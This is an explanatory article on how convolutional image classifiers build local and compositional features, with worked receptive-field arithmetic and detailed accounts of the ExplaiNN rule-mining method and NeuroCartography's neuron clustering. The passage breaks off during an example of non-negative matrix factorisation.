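# Locality and Compositionality of Features in Convolutional Networks: What Co-activating Neurons Show

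## What do locality and compositionality mean in a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to turn an image into an output, most often the name of the thing in the picture. It works in layers, and each layer computes a new grid of numbers from the grid before it. Researchers used such networks in the 1990s to recognise handwritten characters. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) traces their wide use today to 2012, when a deep convolutional network beat the best earlier systems in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in classifying photographs.

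Convolutional networks are usually described as detecting edges and other small patterns in the early layers, combining these into parts such as wheels or eyes in the middle layers, and combining the parts into objects in the last layers. Not everyone accepts this description. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on reading the weights of an image classifier, reports that many researchers take it for granted that networks contain meaningful detectors, while others think that networks respond mainly to texture and local structure.

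Convolutional networks are usually described as local, meaning that detection starts from small regions, and compositional, meaning that larger features are built from smaller ones. In *What’s in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) report evidence of both from ExplaiNN, a method that finds groups of neurons that fire together. Researchers use each term in several ways, so how strongly such evidence supports either claim depends on which meaning is intended.

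### A small network, layer by layer

Fischer and colleagues trained one of their networks on MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, describes two convolutional layers with 3×3 filters and 2×2 pooling, followed by a fully connected layer of 64 neurons and ten outputs, one per digit. The arithmetic below assumes that pooling follows each convolution and that the network adds no padding (a border of zeros around the image).

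A filter in the first layer is a 3×3 grid of weights. The network lays it over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the nine products. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and does the same. Suppose the filter's left column holds −1s, its middle column 0s and its right column 1s. Over a patch of uniform grey the sum is 0. Over a patch with black (0) on the left and in the middle and white (1) on the right, the sum is 3, so this filter detects vertical edges that go from dark to light. The filter fits in 26 positions across and 26 down, and the 26×26 grid of sums is its activation map.

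*The algebra and the geometry aspect of Deep learning* (2025) writes the operation in general form:

$$O(d,i,j)=\sum_{c}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} I(c,\,is+u,\,js+v)\cdot K(d,c,u,v)$$

Here O(d,i,j) is the output of filter d at row i and column j, I is the input, K holds the weights, and s is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The sum over c runs over the input channels. A greyscale digit has one channel, but the second convolutional layer takes in the maps of all 20 first-layer filters, so each of its 40 filters has 3×3×20 = 180 weights.

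After the sum, a network usually adds a constant (the bias) and applies ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The edge filter above gives −3 on an edge that goes from light to dark, and ReLU turns that into 0.

The weights K(d,c,u,v) do not depend on i or j, so each filter uses the same nine weights everywhere in the image. This is called weight sharing. The 20 filters of the first layer therefore need only 180 weights in total. A fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input, would need about 10.6 million weights to produce 13,520 outputs from 784 pixels. Dumoulin and Visin point out that such a layer also ignores which pixels are neighbours, whereas convolution preserves their order.

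Pooling then shrinks each map. Max pooling, the most common kind, divides the map into 2×2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each, so a small shift of the image often leaves the result unchanged. The first pooling reduces the 26×26 maps to 13×13. The second convolution produces 11×11 maps, and the second pooling reduces these to 5×5, dropping the leftover row and column. The network then unrolls the 40 small maps into a list of 1,000 numbers, which feeds into the fully connected (or dense) layer. Each of the layer's 64 neurons has a separate weight for each number in the list.

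### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the image that can affect it. For a first-layer neuron, this is the 3×3 patch under the filter. The first 2×2 pooling combines neurons whose fields are one pixel apart, so the field grows to 4×4. After pooling, the fields of neighbouring neurons are two pixels apart. The second convolution spans three neurons in each direction, which adds two steps of two pixels and makes the field 8×8. The second pooling combines neurons whose fields are still two pixels apart, so the field grows to 10×10.

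| Stage | Numbers produced | Receptive field | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 26×26×20 = 13,520 | 3×3 | 1 pixel |
| First pooling | 13×13×20 = 3,380 | 4×4 | 2 pixels |
| Second convolution | 11×11×40 = 4,840 | 8×8 | 2 pixels |
| Second pooling | 5×5×40 = 1,000 | 10×10 | 4 pixels |
| Dense layer | 64 | 26×26 | none |

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer l has kernel (filter or pooling window) width k and stride s, the width of the receptive field after L layers is

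$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)$$

In the digit network, the receptive field before the dense layer is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 10 pixels wide. ReLU adds nothing because it works on one number at a time. The dense layer acts like a kernel of width 5 over neighbours four pixels apart, which widens the field to 10 + 16 = 26 pixels. The last two rows and columns of the image never reach the dense layer because pooling dropped a row and a column.

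In large networks, the receptive field soon becomes larger than the image. Araujo and colleagues compute receptive fields of 195 pixels for the image classifier AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for the 50-layer ResNet and 1,311 for Inception-v3, and they note that the receptive fields of the most recent designs usually cover the whole input. These sizes are upper limits. Pixels near the centre have more paths to the neuron and carry more weight, and *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* finds that the region with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

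### Filter, neuron, unit

The literature uses "neuron" to mean either one position in one map or the filter applied across the whole map. *Feature Visualization*, an article on synthesising images that activate parts of a network, uses it for the single position and calls the whole map a channel. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), "neuron" must mean the filter, because each neuron is evaluated hundreds of times per image, once for every overlapping patch. *Zoom In* also uses the word for a filter, since the connection between two "neurons" there can be a 5×5 grid of weights. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* uses both "neurons" and "units" for the same objects.

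Here a filter is a small set of weights, a neuron is one filter at one position (or one element of a dense layer), and a unit is a whole filter or a dense neuron treated as a single detector. The first convolution of the digit network has 20 filters, and so 20 units, but 13,520 neurons. This difference matters for claims about what fires together. The claim that filters 2 and 7 are active on the same images leaves out position. A claim about neurons can describe the layout of the image with only one filter, for example that filter 2 in the top left corner and filter 2 in the centre are active on the same images.

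### Senses of locality

Convolutional layers are wired locally by design: each neuron connects only to a small window of the previous layer, whatever its weights. But this restricts only the connections between one layer and the next. The part of the image that can affect a neuron grows over many layers, and by the end of a deep network, local wiring puts no real limit on which pixels that part includes.

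Positional locality means that a filter is active mainly at certain places in the image. Fischer and colleagues report, for example, that one second-layer filter responds along the top stroke shared by 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Nothing in the network's design produces this locality, and weight sharing, if anything, works against it. If a digit moves four pixels to the right, its pattern in the second pooled map moves one cell to the right with the same values, except near the borders. A filter that fires mostly at the top does so at least partly because the images have the matching shape there. Positional locality therefore needs evidence, and that evidence concerns the filter and the data set together. Dense neurons, by contrast, have a separate weight for every position, so they can treat the top of an image differently from the bottom.

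The third sense of locality is local evidence, meaning that a small patch of the image is enough to activate a neuron or even to determine the classification. The network's wiring doesn't determine whether a small patch is enough. A neuron with a 483-pixel receptive field may respond to a patch of fur thirty pixels wide wherever it appears, or it may respond only to the outline of the whole animal. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm, 2019) cites work by Brendel and Bethge in which a classifier that processed local features independently did surprisingly well.

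Sylvain and colleagues call a representation local if it carries information specific to a patch. They note that a small receptive field does not guarantee this, because a feature that draws on only a small area might in principle still encode only something global, such as the class or colour of the object. They therefore tested for locality on bird photographs with 15 labelled parts, such as the beak, tail and belly. For each part, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the features at each location whether that part was visible there. Networks that did better on this test were also better at recognising bird species absent from their training data.

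### Senses of compositionality

Every convolutional network is compositional in a trivial sense. Olah and colleagues write that each neuron in the classifier they studied is a linear combination of neurons in the previous layer, followed by ReLU. The design guarantees this, even in a network with random weights. The interesting senses of compositionality all require something more.

Part-whole composition also requires that the earlier units detect parts of what the later unit detects. The standard example comes from InceptionV1, a network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. Olah and colleagues found a unit in one of its middle layers that detects cars using earlier units that detect windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. Establishing such a case requires knowing what the earlier units detect and that the later unit uses them, because a unit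 could respond reliably to cars based on shiny metal texture, without using wheels or windows.

Some researchers instead describe a unit's responses with a logical formula. Fischer and colleagues label one group of neurons "Siberian husky AND NOT Malamute" because it is associated with the first of these similar dog breeds and not with the second. Such a formula can be fully accurate without showing how the network computes the response. InceptionV1 also contains a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things, namely cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. "Cat face OR car front OR cat leg" describes its responses well, but these are not parts of a single whole. Olah and colleagues examined the connections between units, which allowed them to report logical operations in the network itself, such as a unit that combines a detector of left-facing dog heads with one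 of right-facing heads.

A group of neurons may also jointly represent a concept that none of them represents alone. ExplaiNN identified five neurons in the last hidden layer of a photograph classifier that are associated with seven flat-faced dog breeds. An image synthesised to activate all five together shows the typical face, while images synthesised for each neuron separately show little that a person can interpret. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) likewise recovered curve detectors that appear only as combinations of several neurons. The neurons in such a group are in the same layer, so none is built from the others, and they need not represent parts of the concept. Sometimes they do, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* summarises the middle-layer patterns behind the label "fireboat" as windows plus crane plus water. But five neurons that each weakly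 represent a whole dog face are a distributed code for the face, which differs from building it out of eyes and a nose.

The last sense concerns whether the code for a part stays the same when its surroundings change. Sylvain and colleagues call a representation f(x) compositional if it is some combination, usually a weighted sum, of the codes g(p) for each part p in D(x), the set of parts in image x. Since g depends only on the part, a wheel must contribute the same code under a car as it does lying in the grass. *Toward Learning a Compositional Visual Representation* (2017), a post by the AI company Vicarious, gives the example of an airliner and a coffee mug, where the activations in the airliner's region should not change when the mug moves closer. The network's design guarantees this for neurons whose receptive fields lie wholly inside the airliner, because the mug cannot affect them.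 Deeper neurons have receptive fields that take in both objects, so whether the mug changes their activations has to be tested.

Sylvain and colleagues allow size and colour as parts in this definition, so a representation can be compositional without being local. If one patch of texture is enough to identify the class, the representation can be local, but it isn't compositional because no parts are combined.

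### Co-activation and confidence

Two neurons co-activate if they are active on the same input more often than expected by chance. Fischer and colleagues use the natural threshold for ReLU, counting a neuron as active (1) if its output is above 0 and inactive (0) if its output is 0. They accept that this discards the strength of the activation. Here is an invented example with three neurons and five images.

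| Image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A rule X → Y states that Y is usually active when X is; X is its head and Y its tail. The confidence of the rule is the share of X's images on which Y is active too:

$$P(Y\ \text{active}\mid X\ \text{active})=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{|T_X|}$$

where T_X is the set of images that activate X. A is active on three images and B on two of those three, so A → B has a confidence of 2/3. The reverse rule, B → A, has a confidence of 1, because A is active every time B is.

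We have to compare a rule's confidence with how often its tail is active across all images. B is active on 2/5 of all images and on 2/3 of the images where A is active, so A and B do co-activate, though five images are far too few to rule out luck. The rule A → C has a perfect confidence of 1 but is uninformative, because C is active on every image.

The arrow does not imply causation either. The same table could come from a network in which B feeds A, or from one in which A and B are unconnected but respond to the same pen stroke. In ExplaiNN, the arrow points in the opposite direction to the computation because the method works back from the output towards the image. The head of a rule is therefore in the later layer and the tail in the earlier one.

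## How does rule mining find neurons that fire together?

Counting how often two given neurons fire together is simple, but choosing which neurons to count is harder because a network often spreads one concept over several neurons, and its design doesn't show which ones. Fischer and colleagues point out that a prototype can show what a group of neurons responds to, but someone has to pick the group first. ExplaiNN picks groups automatically by searching for rules between two layers.

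### Too many groups and too many rules

The second pooled layer of the digit network has 1,000 neurons, which can form about 8 trillion different groups of five. There are 2⁷⁴ possible rules (about 2 × 10²²) between the ten outputs and the 64 dense neurons, since each of the 74 neurons can be in a rule or not.

Association rule mining, a type of data analysis developed around records of what shoppers buy together, looks for rules X → Y in large tables. The traditional approach keeps every rule that is frequent enough and has a high enough confidence, which produces many redundant rules. If five items always occur together, any rule with some of them in X and others in Y has a confidence of 1, and there are 180 such rules. With ten items there are 57,002.

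In *Sets of Robust Rules, and How to Find Them*, Fischer and Vreeken ran Apriori, the classic rule-mining algorithm, on a table of about 8,000 mushrooms with some 120 yes-or-no attributes. They kept only rules that had a confidence of at least 90% and covered at least 10% of the rows, and still got close to 10 million. Significance tests still left too many results. On tables of random noise with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, Kingfisher, a rule miner based on Fisher's exact test, and Hyper+, a miner of noise-tolerant patterns, both returned up to millions of results.

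All these methods evaluate each rule separately. Fischer and Vreeken's method, GRAB, instead scores the whole set of rules, so a rule that repeats what another covers makes the score worse. GRAB found no rules in the random noise and 65 in the mushroom table, where Kingfisher found about 81,000. ExplaiNN applies the same idea to neurons, with a more flexible kind of rule.

### From images to a table

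ExplaiNN works on two layers at a time. Fischer and colleagues run every image in a data set through the network and record which neurons in each layer are active, using the threshold of 0. Each image becomes a row in a table of 1s and 0s, and each neuron becomes a column. For the outputs and the dense layer of the digit network, the table has 74 columns.

The digit network's output layer uses a softmax function, which gives every class a positive number, so a threshold of 0 would count all ten outputs as active on every image. Fischer and colleagues therefore count exactly one class as active per image.

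Mining backwards from the output is useful because the outputs have names, so each group of neurons found in the first round comes with a list of classes. These groups can then serve as heads in the next round. In VGG-S, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, Fischer and colleagues mined rules from the output to the last hidden layer, from there to the layer before it, and from there to the last convolutional layer, which gives chains of the form X → Y → Z. Rules can also connect layers that are not adjacent. In the digit network, they mined rules from the outputs directly to each convolutional layer.

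### Scoring rules in bits

ExplaiNN scores a set of rules by the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest full description of the data. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (Galbrun, 2022) illustrates the idea with a thousand repetitions of the word "baobab". A one-line program can print that string, but a program that prints a random string of the same length has to contain the whole string.

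The description has two parts, and its total length is

$$L(D,M)=L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the rules and L(D | M) the number needed to describe the table once the rules are known. Every added rule makes the first part longer, so it is worth adding only if it shortens the second part by more. Nobody actually compresses anything. Galbrun stresses that only the lengths matter, so they can include fractions of a bit.

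It helps to imagine a sender who must transmit the table to a receiver. With no rules, the sender transmits each column separately. If neuron I is active on |T_I| of the n images, there are "n choose |T_I|" ways to place its 1s, and picking out the right one takes

$$\log_2\binom{n}{|T_I|}$$

bits. The receiver also has to know the number of 1s in the column. For this the code charges the parametric complexity

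$$L_{pc}(n)=\log_2\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\Big(\frac{k}{n}\Big)^{k}\Big(\frac{n-k}{n}\Big)^{n-k}$$

which is 3.72 bits for 100 images and grows only slowly with n.

This baseline already prevents uninformative rules about neurons that are always active. A column of all 1s has only one possible arrangement, so encoding its pattern takes 0 bits and no rule can shorten the encoding.

With rules, the sender transmits the columns of the later layer first. For each rule X → Y, the receiver then knows T_X, the images on which the rule applies. The sender only has to say on which of these the rule also holds, meaning that the neurons in Y are active too. Any activations that no rule covers follow at the end. This gives

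$$L(D\mid M)=\sum_{X\to Y\in M}\log_2\binom{|T_X|}{|T_{Y|X}|}+\sum_{I}\log_2\binom{n}{|T'_I|}$$

T_{Y|X} is the set of images on which the rule holds, and T'_I is the set of images on which neuron I is active but no rule covers that activation. The first sum is the description length of the activations encoded with the rules, and the second is that of the remaining activations.

The cost of the rules themselves, for a table with m columns, is

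$$L(M)=m\,L_{pc}(n)+L_{\mathbb N}(|M|)+\sum_{X\to Y\in M}\Big(L_{\mathbb N}(|X|)+L_{\mathbb N}(|Y|)+L(X)+L(Y)+L_{pc}(|T_X|)\Big)$$

The terms are as follows:

- m L_pc(n) covers the number of 1s in each column, as in the baseline.
- L_ℕ(|M|) encodes how many rules there are. L_ℕ is a standard code for whole numbers of unknown size, and costs 1.52 bits for the number 1 and 2.52 bits for the number 2.
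- L_ℕ(|X|) and L_ℕ(|Y|) encode how many neurons are in the head and in the tail.
- L(X) and L(Y) identify those neurons. A neuron x costs −log₂(|T_x| / Σ|T_I|) bits, where the sum runs over all columns, so neurons that are active more often have shorter codes.
- L_pc(|T_X|) covers the number of images on which the rule holds.

### A worked example

*Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* uses an example table with 100 rows and four items, which can stand for 100 images and four neurons. A is active in 40 rows, B in 35, C in 33 and D in 35. B and C are both active in 30 of the 40 rows where A is active. The table below compares the description length of the baseline with the description length after adding the single rule A → BC.

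| Part of the description | Baseline | With A → BC |
|---|---|---|
| Rows with A | 93.47 | 93.47 |
| Which 30 of A's 40 rows the rule holds in | none | 29.66 |
| Rows with B (all 35, or the 5 left over) | 89.82 | 26.17 |
| Rows with C (all 33, or the 3 left over) | 87.93 | 17.30 |
| Rows with D | 89.82 | 89.82 |
| Number of 1s in each of the four columns | 14.88 | 14.88 |
| The rule itself | none | 13.14 |
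| **Total bits** | **375.92** | **284.44** |

The rule shortens the encoding of the columns of B and C by 134.28 bits because it covers most of their activations. Using the rule takes 29.66 bits and describing it takes 13.14, so the total encoding is 91.48 bits shorter. The example leaves out L_ℕ(|M|), which would add 1.52 bits for a model with one rule and would not change the outcome.

ExplaiNN would reach this rule in stages. Suppose B and C occur with A only in those 30 rows. By the same formula, adding A → B reduces the total from 375.92 to 351.95 bits, and then adding A → C reduces it to 321.09. Merging the two rules into A → BC reduces it to 284.44, mainly because the sender no longer lists the same 30 rows twice.

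Merging the two rules saves bits only because B and C are active in the same rows. If each still accompanied A in 30 rows, but they overlapped in only 22 of these, about as many as expected by chance, the merged rule would take 347.70 bits, almost 27 more than two separate rules. The score thus reflects a distinction that Fischer and Vreeken draw between the two models. A → B and A → C together mean that B and C each tend to accompany A, while A → BC means that they also tend to occur with each other when A is present.

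The example also shows how much co-activation a rule needs. A is active in 40 rows and B in 35% of all rows, so if they were independent, they would share about 14 rows. The next table shows how adding A → B would change the total for different overlaps, again using the simple formula.

| Rows with both A and B | Confidence of A → B | Change in total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 35% | +25.4 |
| 24 | 60% | +3.1 |
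| 25 | 62.5% | −0.6 |
| 30 | 75% | −24.0 |

Adding the rule A → B shortens the total description only if A and B share at least 25 rows, well above chance. This strictness comes partly from the encoding. Once the sender has transmitted the rule, the receiver knows B's value in all 40 rows with A, yet the formula still calculates the code length of the remaining activations as if they could be in any of the 100 rows. Galbrun notes that such design choices can introduce bias and have led critics to accuse designers of unfairly influencing the results. Here the bias is against weak rules. When ExplaiNN finds a rule, the neurons co-activate considerably more often than chance predicts, at least under this simple encoding, but the absence of a rule does not show that two neurons are independent.

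### Rules that tolerate missing neurons

So far, a rule applies only if every neuron in its head is active, and holds only if every neuron in its tail is active too. This is too strict for real activations, where one inactive neuron out of five would make the rule fail. It is also useless for classes, because an image is never both a 3 and a 5, and a rule whose head requires both labels would never apply.

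Fischer and colleagues therefore give each rule two thresholds. The rule applies when at least l of the neurons in its head are active and holds when at least k of the neurons in its tail are. Setting l = 1 turns the head into an "or", so {3, 5} → Y applies to every image of a 3 or a 5. Setting l to the size of the head gives "and", and values in between give an approximate "and". GRAB already allowed missing items in the tail but required every item in the head. The more flexible heads allow ExplaiNN to find groups of neurons shared between classes.

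The description still has to reproduce the table exactly, so the sender also transmits corrections. Where the rule holds, these list the tail neurons that are silent after all. Where it applies but does not hold, they list the tail neurons that are active anyway. If there are e⁻ corrections of the first type and e⁺ of the second, they cost

$$\log_2\binom{|T_{Y|X}|\cdot|Y|}{e^-}+\log_2\binom{(|T_X|-|T_{Y|X}|)\cdot|Y|}{e^+}$$

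bits, plus a few more for the numbers of corrections.

The score determines k. In an invented example, a rule with four neurons in its tail applies to 40 images. All four neurons are active on 20 images, three on 12, one on 4 and none on 4. With k = 4, recording where the rule holds and correcting the errors takes about 114 bits, because the 12 images with three active neurons count as failures and need many corrections. With k = 3, the total falls to about 96 bits. With k = 1, it rises to about 107 bits, because the rule then also holds on the 4 images with only one active neuron. ExplaiNN would therefore choose k = 3. It can choose k for each rule separately, because changing k for one rule doesn't change the number of bits the other rules need.

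How strongly a rule indicates co-activation depends on k. If k is close to the size of the tail, the neurons in the tail usually fire together. If k is 1, the rule requires only that one of them is active, so sharing a tail is much weaker evidence that they fire together. The penalty for corrections makes such loose tails less likely but does not exclude them.

### The search

There are too many possible sets of rules for a computer to score them all. A simple greedy search may not be reliable either, because the rules don't have diminishing returns, where each rule adds less value the more rules the model already contains.

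Fischer and Vreeken give a counterexample with 1,000 rows, in which B is active in 700. A₁ covers 500 of B's rows, and A₂ and A₃ cover another 100 each. If the model already contains A₁ → B, 200 of B's activations remain unexplained. Adding A₃ → B reduces these to 100 and saves about 252 bits on B's column. If the model also contains A₂ → B, adding A₃ → B reduces the unexplained activations from 100 to 0 and saves about 464 bits. A rule can therefore look less useful early in the search than it would later.

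ExplaiNN searches for a good set of rules but doesn't guarantee that it is the best. In *More than the sum of its parts*, Fischer (2022) describes the search as two separate stages. The first adds rules with a single neuron in the tail, and the second merges them.

In the first stage, ExplaiNN takes each neuron y in the earlier layer and calculates the confidence of x → y for every neuron or class x in the later layer. It keeps each x whose confidence is above a threshold θ and sorts them from highest to lowest. Suppose, for example, that θ is 0.5 and that y is active on 90% of 7s, 85% of 5s, 80% of 3s and less than half of the images of every other digit. The list is then 7, 5, 3. ExplaiNN tries the heads {7}, {7, 5} and {7, 5, 3} and adds the rule that saves the most bits, if any of them saves bits. It scores only three of the 1,023 possible heads for ten digits, but it never tries {7,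 3} at this stage. Between hidden layers, it also tries every value of l for each head. When the head consists of classes, only l = 1 makes sense.

In the second stage, ExplaiNN merges rules whose heads are similar. Suppose that a second neuron, z, has ended up with the rule {7, 5} → z, while y has {7, 5, 3} → y. The two heads differ by one label. A second threshold, μ, sets the largest difference allowed, so with μ = 1 the pair qualifies. ExplaiNN then scores two possible replacements, one with the union of the heads and one with their intersection:

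- {7, 5, 3} → {y, z}
- {7, 5} → {y, z}

A merger becomes a candidate if it shortens the description. In each round, ExplaiNN makes the merger that saves the most bits, along with other good ones that involve different tail neurons. It stops when no merger saves any bits. Allowing heads that differ slightly lets it correct some early choices, such as when noise added a 3 to one head but not to the other.

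Fischer and colleagues introduce θ and μ mainly to save time. The lowest score always comes from the widest search, with θ at 0 and μ high enough to allow any two heads to merge. But the thresholds also affect which rules can appear. θ is a threshold on raw confidence, which doesn't account for how often the neuron is active overall. A neuron that is active on 40% of husky photographs and 1% of all others carries information about huskies, but a θ of 0.5 would exclude it from any rule that starts from that class. The authors see this partly as an advantage, since it lets the user skip rules of little interest.

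The merging stage takes up most of the running time. If the earlier layer has p neurons, Fischer gives this stage a worst-case time proportional to n × p⁴, because there can be up to p mergers, p² pairs to compare before each one, and up to p values of k to check for each pair. He reports that the search is much faster in practice because MDL keeps the number of rules small. The search can handle several thousand neurons at once but not a whole network, so tracing a path through many layers requires linking the results of separate searches.

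### A test on planted rules

To test whether this search finds the right rules, Fischer and colleagues generated tables with known rules in them. Each table had 10,000 rows and between 10 and 500 planted rules, each with up to five items in the head and up to five in the tail. They drew each rule's frequency at random between 2% and 8% of rows and its confidence between 50% and 100%. They then flipped 0.1% of all entries between 0 and 1 and added five columns that belonged to no rule. They repeated each experiment ten times.

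In the first experiment, the items in each head were mutually exclusive, like class labels. Counting only exact matches, Fischer and colleagues report high precision (most of the rules ExplaiNN returned were planted) and high recall (it found most of the planted rules). ExplaiNN returned no redundant rules.

In the second experiment, the items in each head occurred together. The authors planted 100 rules and increased the share of flipped entries in steps from 0.1% to 10%. Given the rules' frequencies, only about 4% to 5% of the entries are 1s before any flipping, so flipping 10% adds more false 1s than there were true ones. The paper describes ExplaiNN as robust even with almost as much noise as signal, which is roughly the 5% setting.

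These results show that the search works on data that fit its assumptions. The planted rules had short heads and tails and high confidence, and the noise affected each entry independently. Activations in a convolutional network fit these assumptions less well. For example, neighbouring neurons share most of their receptive fields, so their errors are likely to occur together. The test also did not involve a network, so it cannot show whether a rule reflects how the later layer computes its output. Fischer and Vreeken acknowledge the same limit for GRAB, which "can only reward correlation".

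Fischer and colleagues did not run other rule miners on these tables, because tests of GRAB had already compared it with several. Those tests used 20,000 rows and up to 1,000 items, with 1% of entries flipped. GRAB found close to the true number of rules, while Kingfisher and Hyper+ each found more than ten times the true number. Pack, another method based on MDL, also found far too many and ran out of memory on tables with more than 92 columns.

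On ordinary hardware, ExplaiNN took minutes on real networks for the digits and a set of flower photographs, and up to six hours for ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues have published the C++ code. Each search returned between a few hundred and about 3,000 rules, with more for larger networks and later layers. Traditional miners return many times more, but 3,000 rules are still a lot to inspect by eye, and the paper presents its ImageNet results through selected examples.

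## How else can neurons be grouped, and do the groups differ?

ExplaiNN groups neurons that are active on the same images. In photographs of cars, two wheel detectors and a tarmac detector may all be active, so all three could be in the tail of one rule, even though the tarmac detector responds to something that usually appears with wheels, not to wheels. Several other methods use information that ExplaiNN doesn't, such as where two activation maps overlap, how strong the activations are, or which weights connect the units. Groups from different methods therefore mean different things, even when they share some units.

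### Units that respond in the same place

*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) summarises what InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. It clusters units within a layer in two stages.

The first stage finds the 200 images that activate each unit most strongly. It compares two units i and j by the Jaccard similarity of their image sets, which is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

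$$s=\frac{|X_i\cap X_j|}{|X_i\cup X_j|}$$

Two random sets of 200 images would share only 0.03 images on average, so even a modest overlap is unlikely to be luck.

Comparing all pairs of units would take time proportional to the square of their number. NeuroCartography avoids this with min-hashing, which numbers all the images in random order and records the lowest number in each unit's set. The probability that two units have the same lowest number is exactly s, because every image in the combined set is equally likely to come first, and the numbers match only if that image is in both sets. The system repeats this many times and arranges the results in b bands of r numbers each. Two units land in the same group if all r numbers match in at least one band, which happens with probability

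$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

The first stage uses r = 3 and b = 2,000. With these settings, two units that share 36 of their 200 images have an 86% chance of being grouped together, while two that share 8 have a chance below 2%.

This stage can still put car detectors and road detectors in one group, since cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The second stage separates them by position. It marks the cells of each activation map where the output is above 0 and compares the marked cells by Jaccard similarity, again using hashing, with r = 15 and b = 20. On any one image, two units have about an even chance of matching if their active areas overlap by 80%, but less than a 0.1% chance if they overlap by 50%. However, NeuroCartography checks up to 100 images for each first-stage group, and a single match joins two units.

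Park and colleagues describe the marked cells as highly activated, but a threshold of 0 also includes weak activations. Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for how often units are active, whereas ExplaiNN's score discounts neurons that are nearly always active. With Jaccard similarity, two unrelated units that are each active in 90% of cells would overlap by about 82% by chance.

The second stage can also separate units that people would group together. InceptionV1 has several curve detectors, each responding to a different orientation. The first stage grouped them because they respond to the same images, but the second stage split them because they respond in different places. NeuroCartography also cannot divide a polysemantic unit between clusters.

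To test whether people could recognise the clusters, Park and colleagues recruited 244 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each question showed image patches for six units. Usually five units came from one cluster and the sixth from elsewhere in the network, but in some sets all six were random. Workers picked the patches that belonged together, if any, and described what they had in common. They made 3,374 judgements of 99 sets.

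| | NeuroCartography | Hand-picked clusters | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches wrongly included | 11.8% | 6.1% | 30.6% (random sets) |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.50 (chance) |
| Similarity of workers' descriptions | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 (different clusters) |

The area under the ROC curve measures how well the share of workers who included a patch separates cluster members from intruders, where 1 is perfect separation. The error rate on random sets shows how readily people see patterns that aren't there. NeuroCartography did much better than the random baseline, though not quite as well as manual selection.

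But the test was fairly easy, because the intruder could come from anywhere in the network. A patch of plain texture stands out among five dog faces. The second stage is meant to separate detectors of things that occur together, so a harder test would put a road detector among five car detectors. The workers also saw only the patches that activate each unit most strongly, so their answers are little evidence about weaker activations.

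### Units that respond in the same pictures

NeuroCartography also has a separate way to represent things that occur together. It gives every unit, in any layer, a vector and places units close together if they often share images among their top 200. For each image, the system lists the units that have it in their top 200, shuffles the list and takes neighbouring entries as related pairs. It then adjusts the vectors V to minimise

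$$J=-\sum_{(i,j)\in D}\Big(\ln\sigma(a_{ij})+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\big[\sigma(-a_{im})\,\sigma(-a_{jm})\big]\Big)$$

D is the set of related pairs, a_ij is the dot product of the vectors of units i and j, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term moves the vectors of related units closer together. The second moves them away from the vectors of M = 10 randomly chosen units. Without the second term, all the vectors could point the same way. A further step reduces the vectors to a two-dimensional map.

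Position within the image doesn't affect this map, so a unit that detects dog faces ends up near units that detect furry bodies, even though a face and a body occupy different places. Closeness in the clusters suggests that two units detect the same thing, while closeness on this map suggests that they detect things found together. Those things need not be parts of a whole, as a dog's face and body are. Units that detect cars and roads would be just as close.

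A few units lie far from all the others. Park and colleagues found that these detect watermarks, which can appear on a photograph of anything. The watermark units often fire with each other but aren't regularly associated with any object.

### Factors of a single image

NeuroCartography and ExplaiNN both discard the strength of activations when they compare neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on ways to display what a network detects, groups activations in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) using non-negative matrix factorisation, which keeps their strength.

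The method takes one layer's activations on one image and arranges them in a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each unit. It then approximates A as the product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

$$A_{pu}\approx\sum_{f=1}^{k}S_{pf}\,U_{fu}$$

Here k is the number of factors, U_fu is the weight of unit u in factor f, and S_pf is the strength of factor f at position p. The usual algorithms choose S and U to minimise the squared error. In the following invented example, three units respond at four positions in a picture of a dog on grass.

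| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Right ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ear tip against grass | 2 | 1 | 3 |

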